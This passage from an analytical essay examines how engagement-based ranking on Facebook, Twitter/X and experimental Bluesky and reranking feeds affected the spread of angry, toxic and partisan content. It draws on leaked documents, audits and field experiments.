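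Facebook's data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In spring 2020, the company reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts, after early tests showed this slowed the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

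Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team dedicated to finding and limiting such problems. Stone's point is sound, but the claim in the memos was narrower and concerned how the new weights affected posts on Facebook.

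### The weight of the angry reaction

Facebook had introduced five reaction emojis besides the like: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced their weights through the leaked documents for the Washington Post. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response. They also habitually gave new features high weights to encourage people to use them. Live video at one point had a weight of up to 600.

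The table shows how the weights changed. Its last column uses an invented misleading post, shared by a friend, with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of an angry reaction. That post competes with a harmless one that has a 6 percent chance of a like and always scores 0.06.

| Period | "Angry", in likes | "Love", in likes | Score of the misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.12 |
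| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

The misleading post outranks the harmless one until 2020 and then falls below it.

Staff had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, but the ranking counted those clicks in a post's favour, so users who followed his advice would see more posts like it.

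Critics of the Post's article objected to its emphasis on anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that Facebook had given all the new reactions the higher weight. Wolfe (2021), in *Reason*, noted that people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry". A 2020 document gives weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. With a weight of five for each emoji, "angry" would supply less than 2 percent of the points from these three actions.

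The critics are right that Facebook did not single out anger for promotion, and that most of the added weight went to posts people loved. But according to the 2019 finding, the weight from angry reactions fell mostly on a few kinds of post. Because ranking compares individual posts, that weight can greatly affect how those posts rank even if its total is small.

Knowing this, staff proposed in July 2019 to count several reactions as no more than a like, or as nothing. Managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" in the decision not to treat different emotions differently. A similar proposal failed later that year. In 2020, research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook then cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes and, in September,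 set the weight of "angry" to zero.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, users' level of activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large these effects were, and Facebook made other adjustments along with the cut, including a higher weight for "love" and "sad" and an end to points for single-character comments. The result supports the claim that less weight on anger reduced harmful posts, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from that change.

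Hand-set rules could not reliably make up for the weights. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post that its systems judged harmful. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached as much as a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

### Outside evidence on the 2018 change

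In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) looked for the effect of the new ranking on the public Facebook pages of more than a thousand local party organizations in the United States. They used a changepoint model, which estimates when a series of numbers shifts to a new pattern. The model estimated that engagement with Republican pages rose sharply near the end of 2018.

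Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the share counts.

| Shares of local parties' posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |

Republican shares grew about elevenfold and Democratic shares almost fourfold, even though 2018 was an election year, 2019 was not, and Democratic parties posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, no comparable rise appeared on Twitter. This is evidence that a general surge in Republican enthusiasm was not the whole explanation.

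The dates fit less neatly, because Facebook announced the change in January but Democratic pages still led in the first half of the year. Reuning and colleagues match the later Republican rise to what the leaks revealed about the ranking in autumn 2018, but they could not see the algorithm and do not claim to have established the cause. Share counts also depend on how many people saw each post. In June 2018 the national Republican leadership complained to Facebook that the changes were hurting conservatives. So the objective did not show which party's local pages would gain, and the people with most at stake did not foresee it.

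Germano and colleagues tested whether the change affected opinions. In their model, more weight on likes and shares raises polarization when people with extreme views share more readily. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than a comparison group did over the same period.

The paper's evidence from Italy comes from 26,558 interviews by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. It compares people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the change, the internet group became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right, against an overall average of 36 percent. The gap opened in the third month. Affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward its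 rivals, rose by 0.067 points on a measure with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.57. That is about 0.12 SD, although the paper's text gives 0.9, apparently a misprint.

The Ipsos survey had no questions about Facebook, so internet use served as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected people who followed politics online differently from those who watched television. Excluding January to March made the estimates larger, but opinions can keep shifting after an election.

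The American data identify Facebook users directly. In 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys between 2016 and 2019, Facebook users became up to 7 percentage points more likely, relative to users of other social media, to call themselves very liberal or very conservative. Before the change, an average of 19 percent chose those labels. In the version of the estimate with the fullest controls, Facebook users started about 5 points less likely than the others to choose them and ended about 2 points more likely. But with only three surveys before the change and three after, it is hard to tell whether the groups were already converging, and one version of the estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

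Both results are in the direction Germano and colleagues' model predicts. Neither survey recorded what people saw, so they cannot show that the weights on comments and reshares caused the results, rather than another change on Facebook or in politics at the time.

### Where the explanation fell short

"The algorithm maximizes engagement" described Facebook's feed equally well in 2017, 2018 and late 2020, so it cannot explain why the feed's contents differed between those dates. The phrase alone might have led someone to expect more video in 2018, since video kept people on the site. Facebook knew the new target and correctly expected time spent to fall. The phrase also leaves out what caused the harms, which is that people often comment on and reshare what angers them, and that publishers and political parties would notice this. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said the platform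 had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

The phrase explains the angry reaction even less well. If setting its weight to zero did not reduce activity, the previous weight had not been needed to keep people active, and the goal of maximizing activity cannot explain why Facebook kept it through three years of warnings. Managers' reluctance to rank one emotion below another explains it better. Engagement does explain Zuckerberg's response on downstream MSI, because the record shows that he was protecting a specific measure, interactions, and made any launch depend on how many would be lost.

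### Meta's ranking since 2020

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. The company had begun reducing civic content in the feed earlier that year.

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 40 American news organizations and 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, from January 2016 to February 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by about 78 percent, a much larger change than those of 2018 and 2020, while reactions to the non-news pages rose. News organizations had not cut back their posting, Facebook had not lost users,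 and news posts on other platforms had not seen a similar decline. Reactions are only a stand-in for views, but given these comparisons, the most plausible cause is that Facebook deliberately reduced the reach of news.

Meta ended its demotion of civic content in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, and relaxed its moderation rules. Reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality outlets. Over the whole period, posts from those outlets averaged 2,924 reactions, compared with 915 for high-quality ones, so an engagement ranker without the demotion would probably favour them. The data end on 13 February 2025, about a month after the reversal, which is too soon to tell where reactions would settle.

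In October 2021, Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever said that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero. Unlike X, Meta has not released its ranking code, so outsiders in 2026 cannot check whether it still does.

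## Twitter and X: angrier posts than the followed accounts supply

Unlike Facebook's staff, who could change a weight and measure how the feed responded, researchers outside Twitter could only record what reached people's screens. Starting in late 2022, three teams used browser extensions to copy volunteers' feeds, and each compared the ranked feeds with what the accounts those volunteers followed had posted. Two of the teams also asked users what they wanted or valued. These answers are stated preferences, while the preferences a ranking system infers from clicks are called revealed preferences.

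### Ten ranked posts and ten new ones

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited the ranked feed from 11 to 27 February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter first published its code. The researchers recruited 806 American adults through a website that pays people to take part in studies. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from each participant's chronological feed. They left out advertisements.

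Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). If they considered a post political, they also judged its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. They were not told which feed a post came from, although the like counts may have been a clue, since the median ranked post had 744 likes and the median chronological post had 39.

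The four rounds produced 1,730 pairs of feeds, and some people took part in more than one round. The table shows the effect of ranking relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD).

| | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Happiness expressed by the author | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |
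| Whether the reader wanted such posts | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feeds were also more partisan and contained more out-group animosity, each by 0.24 SD. They made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

The SD here measures how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another, and it can make a modest change look large. Chronological feeds averaged 0.352 for anger on the scale from 0 to 4, with an SD of about 0.4, and ranking raised the average to 0.545. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, same title) gives the results as percentages. Readers saw some anger in 26 percent of ranked posts and 18 percent of chronological ones. Among political posts, the figures were 62 and 52 percent. Hostility toward the other side appeared in about 12 percent of all ranked posts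 and about 8.5 percent of chronological ones.

Both feeds contained about the same number of political posts, so the ranker had picked angrier ones rather than more of them. Readers can misjudge an author's feelings, especially an opponent's, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the posts. It rated the ranked political posts as even angrier and otherwise gave similar results.

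The chronological feed controls for whom participants chose to follow, but the ranked feed showed more posts from accounts they did not follow. These made up 43 percent of the ranked feed and 31 percent of the chronological one, where many were probably reposts. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from accounts that participants had not chosen. Participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole, and about 77 percent leaned left. Most of the political effects still held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

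The share of political posts that came from the right doubled from 8 to 16 percent for left-leaning users, while the share from the left stayed at 21 percent for right-leaning users. The filter bubble theory predicts that both shares would fall.

Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, may account for some of the increase. His posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a gain of 1,236. The next most amplified account gained 144. Milli and colleagues found Musk's amplification abnormally high. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which he denied. An engagement ranker might favour Musk because he is popular, but his gain was more than eight times the next largest, which makes a manually set rule plausible.

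### The prediction about readers' feelings

The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected ranked posts to express more emotion of every kind, because earlier studies had linked emotion to engagement. But they expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They assumed that the company's A/B tests would favour a ranking that keeps users coming back, and that people who feel good are more likely to return.

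Readers reported more of all four emotions: happiness (up 0.12 SD), as expected, but also anxiety, sadness (0.09) and anger (0.27). Milli and colleagues describe their hypothesis about readers' emotions as the only one without supporting evidence. However, their hypothesis about the emotions expressed in posts was only partly right, since expressed happiness did not detectably rise.

This prediction from the upper level of optimization failed. Angry people may come back too, Twitter's tests may have been too short to catch departures, or staff may have given more weight to other measures. The audit cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it did not record whether participants returned. Twitter's internal tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, showed that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. In this case, the ranking score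 predicted readers' anger better than the company's commercial goal did.

The link between enjoyment and returning is also less simple than the hypothesis assumed. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If this also holds for feeds, a ranker that learns from clicks could show users posts they enjoy in the moment but make them less willing to return.

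### A feed built from users' own ratings

Overall, users wanted slightly more of the ranked posts (65 percent) than of the chronological ones (63 percent). But among political posts, 22 percent of the ranked ones were unwanted, compared with 16 percent of the chronological ones. A defender of engagement ranking can fairly say that clicks were a reasonable guide to most of what people wanted, but clicks were a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

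Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts a user had rated as 1 if the user wanted such posts, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. They then built the new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

This feed was less angry and hostile than the ranked one. Expressed anger was 0.11 SD higher than in the chronological feed, compared with 0.47 SD higher in the ranked feed, and out-group animosity was 0.05 SD higher, compared with 0.24 SD. Half of the pool came from the ranked feed, so ten posts drawn at random would have shown about half of the ranked feed's increases, or roughly 0.24 and 0.12 SD. Selecting posts by users' ratings therefore reduced hostility more than mixing the two feeds would have.

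Most of the reduction came from removing posts by the other side, including its attacks on the user's own side. Attacks by the user's own side on the other side remained about as common, making up 34 percent of political posts in the ranked feed and 33 percent in the stated-preference feed. The stated-preference feed would have been calmer, but also closer to a filter bubble.

The researchers then tried a variant that subtracted half a point from any hostile post. Suppose a user wants to see a friendly post and a post in which her party insults its opponents, and is indifferent to a third. The first feed gives the two wanted posts the same score and orders them at random. The variant scores them 1 and 0.5, so the friendly post comes first, but the insult still ranks above the third post. The variant halved the share of posts hostile to users' opponents, to 17 percent. Users' ratings were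 as high as before, so most had tolerated the hostility without needing it to be satisfied.

Both simulations drew on only about twenty posts per user, half of them already selected by the ranker. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce in that pool. People's answers may also have reflected what they thought they ought to want, which is one reason economists tend to trust choices more than surveys. And a post's rating doesn't measure how people would feel after a month of similar posts.

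Earlier work by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement increased exposure to users' own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may prefer their own party more deliberately than their own race or religion. If so, ranking by stated preferences would reduce racial and religious bias but increase partisan bias.

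Platforms use surveys and "show less" buttons in ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that predicting survey answers can improve retention. Engagement remains dominant partly because users click far more often than they answer surveys, so platforms have much less survey data to learn from. Explaining a feed by its objective therefore requires considering what the company can measure as well as what it wants.

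### The French audit

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, recorded the desktop feeds of French volunteers over the same winter. Their baseline was everything a volunteer's followed accounts had published over about two weeks, rather than the ten newest posts. A kind of post had zero amplification if it made up the same share of the feed as of the baseline. They excluded reposts, and they also excluded posts by unfollowed accounts, which made up about 37 percent of the feeds.

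Twitter's feed amplified toxic posts, meaning insults, threats and obscenities, by 49 percent between 14 January and 7 February 2023. This raised their share from about 2.2 percent of what followed accounts published to roughly 3.3 percent of the feed. An earlier period, with 101 volunteers, showed an increase of 32 percent. Neutral posts fell by 9 percent. The two audits used different countries, baselines and ways of measuring hostility, so a quirk of method is unlikely to explain either result.

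Bouchaud and colleagues also report reactions per view, which share counts cannot show. Toxic posts received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts, but 10 to 20 percent fewer reposts. In an invented example using the weights Twitter published that spring, an ordinary post with a 2 percent chance of a like, 0.2 percent of a reply and 0.3 percent of a repost scores 0.040. A toxic post with twice the likes and replies and 15 percent fewer reposts scores 0.077. If Twitter had counted only reposts, the toxic post would have ranked lower.

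An extra 1-in-2,000 chance that the viewer would hide the toxic post or mute its author would be enough to cancel the post's lead, because the 2023 weight for negative feedback was −74.

Other results do not fit a simple engagement objective. Posts with the highest reply rates, above 1.67 percent, were shown 97 percent less than their share of the inventory. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that this is because Twitter favours new material and eventually stops recommending popular posts. Alternatively, some of these posts may have high reply rates because the ranker had shown them to so few people. A post that only 50 people have seen reaches 2 percent with a single reply.

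The French audit also found that ranking amplified posts from accounts that averaged fewer than about 1.4 posts a week by 162 percent, and reduced those from accounts that posted more than ten times a day by 22 percent. This may reflect a rule for keeping feeds varied. A small fraction of the accounts each volunteer followed belonged to the volunteer's own network community, and their posts appeared about twice as often as their share of the inventory. Left-leaning volunteers saw more from accounts that shared their views, as the filter bubble predicts, but the 33 centre-right volunteers saw less. The results for the left differ from the American ones, perhaps because Milli and colleagues included posts from accounts that users did not follow.

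### Personal values and the feed in 2024

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked more broadly whether the ranker promotes posts that express what users care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring for others, tradition, security and protecting nature. A language model trained on people's judgments scored how strongly posts expressed each value. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of reaching the For You feed, using only posts from accounts the participants followed.

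Posts about obeying rules, security and tradition gained most from ranking, while posts about caring for others lost most. To compare this pattern with a person's own values, the researchers used the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists put items in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the lists are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

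where *n* is the number of items. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, tradition, nature, rules. Epstein's estimates put the same four in the order rules, tradition, nature, caring. Caring and rules each differ by three places and the others by none, so the squared differences add up to 18 and the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

The average over real users and all 19 values was much weaker, at −0.150. The next table gives results by party and shows how closely users' values matched their other activity on X.

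| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that X amplified, in the replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but ranking selected the posts from those accounts that matched their values less well. The replication, also preregistered, confirmed the gap between the parties. The correlation for Republicans changed sign between the two studies but was close to zero in both. The finding that X's ranking clashed with users' values therefore comes mainly from the results for Democrats.

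Users underestimated the mismatch. The values Democrats thought X amplified had a correlation of 0.03 with their own values, and for Republicans the correlation was 0.16. The amplification estimates appear to come from a single model of all users. If so, their correlation with a person's values shows how well X's general pattern suited that person, which is weaker evidence about what X had learned from that person's behaviour.

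### How much the replies can explain

Epstein and colleagues propose that the mismatch comes from replies, since people also reply to posts they oppose. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement they recorded, but in Twitter's 2023 code a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a user replies to a post that offends her, the model predicts more replies to similar posts and ranks them higher, so she sees more of them and argues more. Epstein and colleagues think Democrats were more exposed to this loop because they saw more posts that clashed with their values and replied to them.

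A rough calculation shows that rare replies could matter this much. Suppose 68 of 1,000 actions are replies and the rest are likes. With the 2023 weights, the replies contribute 918 points and the likes 466, so replies supply about two-thirds of the total. With the August 2026 weights, they would supply about 42 percent. The weights used in autumn 2024, when the study took place, are not public.

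The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had value scores for only 961 actions by 149 people, and 6.8 percent of 961 is about 65 replies. The match between Democrats' values and the posts they replied to was −0.07, a much weaker mismatch than the −0.23 for posts X amplified, so their replies probably account for only part of that mismatch. X also learns from other users, and posts popular across the platform fitted Republicans' values better. Epstein and colleagues state that their data are consistent with the loop but do not test it as a cause. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026), Epstein says the party gap might come from the supply of right-wing posts or from differences in how people react.

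Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university where much of the work took place, goes further than the paper by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the data, likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched people's values, and only Democrats' replies went mainly to posts that didn't.

This is the clearest case on Twitter or X in which the objective alone isn't enough to predict the result. The result also depends on how heavily the algorithm weights replies and on people's habit of replying to what they oppose, as with the invented user who saw praise of her party and an attack on it. The extra anger and toxicity in 2023 follow more directly from the objective, because people like and reply to toxic posts more, as the French audit measured separately. But that result also depended on how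 Twitter weighted reposts and complaints. Musk's extra reach probably needs a different explanation.

Researchers have also tried ranking by values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments in which 141 and 250 people set weights on Schwartz's values. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. In the Stanford account, Epstein warned that such feeds could do little more than echo users' tastes. Milli and colleagues found the same problem in their simulation.

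After the study appeared in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger. According to 404 Media, Bier added that a month earlier X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code that X published that month, the rule for mutual follows adds 15 points to the reply weight, which quadruples it rather than multiplying it by 15. Bier gave no data and did not define ragebait. If the claim is right, X greatly reduced ragebait by changing whose posts gained the most from replies, while still ranking by engagement.

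## Experiments in which researchers replaced the ranking

The audits of Twitter and X inferred what the ranker rewarded from the posts people saw. Other researchers have written their own rankings and given them to real users. On Bluesky, one team built whole feeds, so it knew each feed's objective. On Facebook, Reddit and X, other teams rearranged the companies' ranked feeds just before users saw them. If a company's order drew the most engagement possible, every rearrangement should have reduced engagement.

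### A feed with a known objective

Bluesky works much like Twitter, but its code is open and outside developers can supply feeds for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used it to test what engagement ranking does to political discussion. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. One feed was chronological, and one ranked posts by expected engagement. The third, "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking but lowered political posts that were toxic or came from people who wrote more than five times a day, and raised constructive ones.

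According to the study's supplement, the team built the engagement feed from about 20 million public posts collected over the eight weeks. They discarded spam, pornography, hate speech, posts by bots and posts not in English, then kept the posts with the most engagement on Bluesky in the past day and the past week. A neural network turned the text of each post into a list of numbers. A search program then found the popular posts whose numbers were closest to those of posts the participant had already engaged with, and the team ranked the results by a weighted sum.

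The feed predicted what a person would engage with from their own past choices and each post's popularity with everyone else. Nothing in that rule favours anger. The model did use politics directly, because one input was the number of political and social posts the participant had engaged with in the previous three days. Even this feed had a hand-set rule, a filter that removed hate speech no matter how many people would have replied to it.

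The team first planned to pay members of a research panel to open anonymous Bluesky accounts. Referees objected that these people would have no friends on the platform and no reputation to protect, and that they could log in, like the first post and leave. The team switched to people who already used Bluesky, and planned to find them through advertisements on Reddit and X. Many sign-ups were fake, so the researchers removed duplicate internet addresses and accepted only accounts with some activity and a biography or profile picture.

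Participants had to keep the assigned feed as their default, log in twice a day, engage at least three times a week by posting, liking, sharing or commenting, and complete a survey every Sunday. These rules ensured that people saw the feeds, but they also set a minimum level of activity. Someone who found the chronological feed dull could not fall below that minimum and remain in the study. The experiment is therefore a good measure of what each feed showed but a poor test of whether a feed would have kept people coming back.

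The researchers also left out people who logged in too rarely or skipped too many surveys. One referee did not think they had registered this rule in advance. More people dropped out of the chronological group than out of the other two, which could distort the comparison. The team later repeated the analysis with looser rules, and according to Brady and colleagues the main conclusions held.

### More outrage, with no clear change in behaviour

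The engagement feed contained more intergroup, moral, emotional, toxic and political content than the chronological feed. A Northwestern University press release, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), reports that the largest increases were in moral outrage and political posts, at about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. If 10 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed had expressed outrage in both periods, the engagement feed would have shown about 14 before the election and 18 after.

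The ranking rule was the same in both periods, so the objective cannot explain why the increase doubled. The election changed what people wrote about and how they reacted, and Bluesky gained new users during the study. In the manuscript that the referees read, the engagement feed served fewer constructive posts than the chronological feed before the election and more afterwards. The researchers had not planned to divide the results at the election, but did so because the division fitted most of the outcomes better. One referee would have preferred the original analysis in the main text. The difference between 37 and 80 percent is therefore less certain than the finding that both are well above zero.

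The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This null result is relevant to the prediction that ranked feeds draw more engagement than chronological ones. The team had registered a narrower question, whether people would engage with more toxic and moralized posts and write more of them. One referee expected such an effect because earlier studies had found that people tend to click on whatever their feed shows them.

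Several things could have hidden an effect. The required activity would have narrowed any difference between the groups. The sample was also fairly small. The researchers had planned for 1,600 people after dropouts, which they calculated was enough to almost certainly detect an effect of 0.2 SD, but feeds usually affect people much less than that. Or the feed may not have worked very well. A company improves its ranking with data from hundreds of millions of users, while Brady's team had a few thousand people and eight weeks.

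People with the engagement feed came to think that the parties disliked each other more, particularly after the election. The referees also wrote in their summary of the manuscript that people with the chronological feed felt less hostile themselves, although the team had downgraded that outcome to exploratory because the sample was too small to measure it reliably.

The result on social norms is harder to interpret. Each week, participants rated, from −50 to 50, how appropriate they found toxic political posts and how appropriate they thought other people found them. The error in a participant's guess is its distance from the average of everyone's own ratings. If the average is −35 and a participant guesses −20, she is off by 15 points and overestimates how tolerant others are.

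The engagement feed made these guesses less accurate. According to Northwestern University's press release, the error went in a direction the researchers had not expected. Brady explained that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". Read literally, that is the woman's mistake, and it is what one would expect if people saw a lot of toxicity and concluded that others accept it. Either something else surprised the researchers or the press release misstates the direction, so the loss of accuracy is more certain than the direction of the error.

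### The referees' objections

*Nature* reviewed the plan before the team collected any data. The published peer review includes two objections that affect how much the experiment can show about objectives.

One referee thought that comparing the contents of the feeds was "almost like a manipulation check", a routine test of whether a treatment worked as intended. If the feed meant to lower toxicity failed to do so, the referee argued, the team should just adjust the feed and start again. Brady replied that earlier work had measured narrower things, such as toxicity or anger, and had not shown that engagement ranking favours moral and emotional posts in general.

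The objection is right about the diversified feed, because the researchers wrote a penalty for toxicity into it. It is weaker for the engagement feed, whose rule did not mention outrage. If Bluesky's users had preferred to like and share jokes, the same rule would have promoted jokes, so the extra outrage is evidence about those users at that time as well as about the rule. The participants were also committed partisans on a left-leaning platform during an election, so it is not surprising that a search for posts like the ones they had engaged with turned up more politics.

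Designers can be wrong about what their own ranking will do. The diversified feed was built to raise constructive posts, but in the manuscript under review it served fewer of them than the engagement feed did, both before and after the election. Before the election, it also served more intergroup content than the engagement feed. One referee asked for an explanation. The reason may be that the rules applied in order of priority. The penalty for frequent posters came first, and if those people wrote many of the constructive posts, the penalty would have removed more of them than the last rule could restore.

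Another referee could not tell whether the engagement feed was meant to imitate Facebook and Instagram as closely as possible or to maximize engagement regardless of how platforms do it. Brady answered that the feed was primarily designed to capture engagement maximization, with Twitter's published code as a reference. The press release describes the feed as designed to mirror the ranking on major platforms.

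The experiment's imitation ranker supports conclusions about X or Facebook only as far as it copies them, and it relied on similarity and popularity, whereas X's ranker weights a separate prediction for each kind of action. The experiment also did not show that the imitation got more engagement than the alternatives, as a feed that maximizes engagement would have to. It did show that a simple ranker, choosing popular posts that resemble a person's past choices, can produce a much angrier and more political feed without being instructed to.

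### Five rearrangements of real feeds

The Bluesky experiment could not test how well the big companies' own rankings do, because it replaced everything. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) kept the companies' feeds but altered them before they reached the screen. A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a user's computer and passed them to the researchers' server, which returned a changed list. The control group saw posts in the companies' own order, but these went through the same server with the same half-second delay, so slower loading cannot explain a difference between the groups.

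The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers had to contact more than 250,000 people, at a cost of over $400,000, to find enough who used these platforms on a desktop or laptop. About 17,000 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Of those, 2,729 were in the control group and the rest received one of five altered feeds.

Three of the five designs won a competition among researchers. The team chose the other two, which use comment-scoring software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw also partly funded them. These two only reordered existing posts and comments. One raised those that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, which the researchers call "bridging" qualities. The other did the same and also lowered those with insults, threats or moral outrage. The three winning designs also changed which posts were in the feed. "Challenging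 Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that broke party stereotypes, such as a Republican defending abortion rights. "Diverse Approval" replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable, interesting and engaging. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15 percent of what a person saw in a day.

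### Effects on attitudes

Across all five designs, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. People felt somewhat warmer toward the other party and somewhat cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the effect equals about two and a half years of growth, but this comparison makes a small effect sound larger than it is. The change in the polarization index was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the 1.5-point change alone was not. The designs had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence.

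Two designs had significant effects individually: the one that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones (−0.042 SD), and Add News (−0.044 SD). Add News was meant to improve people's knowledge of current events, but their knowledge did not change.

The result agrees with an earlier experiment on X alone. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used the same kind of extension to move polarizing posts down people's feeds for ten days. The gap in warmth shrank by 2.1 points. In a preprint of that study, the rates at which people liked and reposted each post they saw did not change significantly, but these rates don't show whether people spent as much time on X.

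The effects were similar in size in the ten-day and six-month experiments, which suggests that the change comes quickly and does not keep growing. Both teams changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a company changed the feeds of all its users, politicians and publishers would notice what now spread, as they did on Facebook after 2018, and the effect might be larger. Stray's team expects a larger effect but could not test this in its experiment.

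### Effects on use

Each minute, the extension recorded whether the user's active page was on one of the three sites. The table shows, in minutes, how each design changed daily use relative to the control group.

| Design | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bridging posts | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
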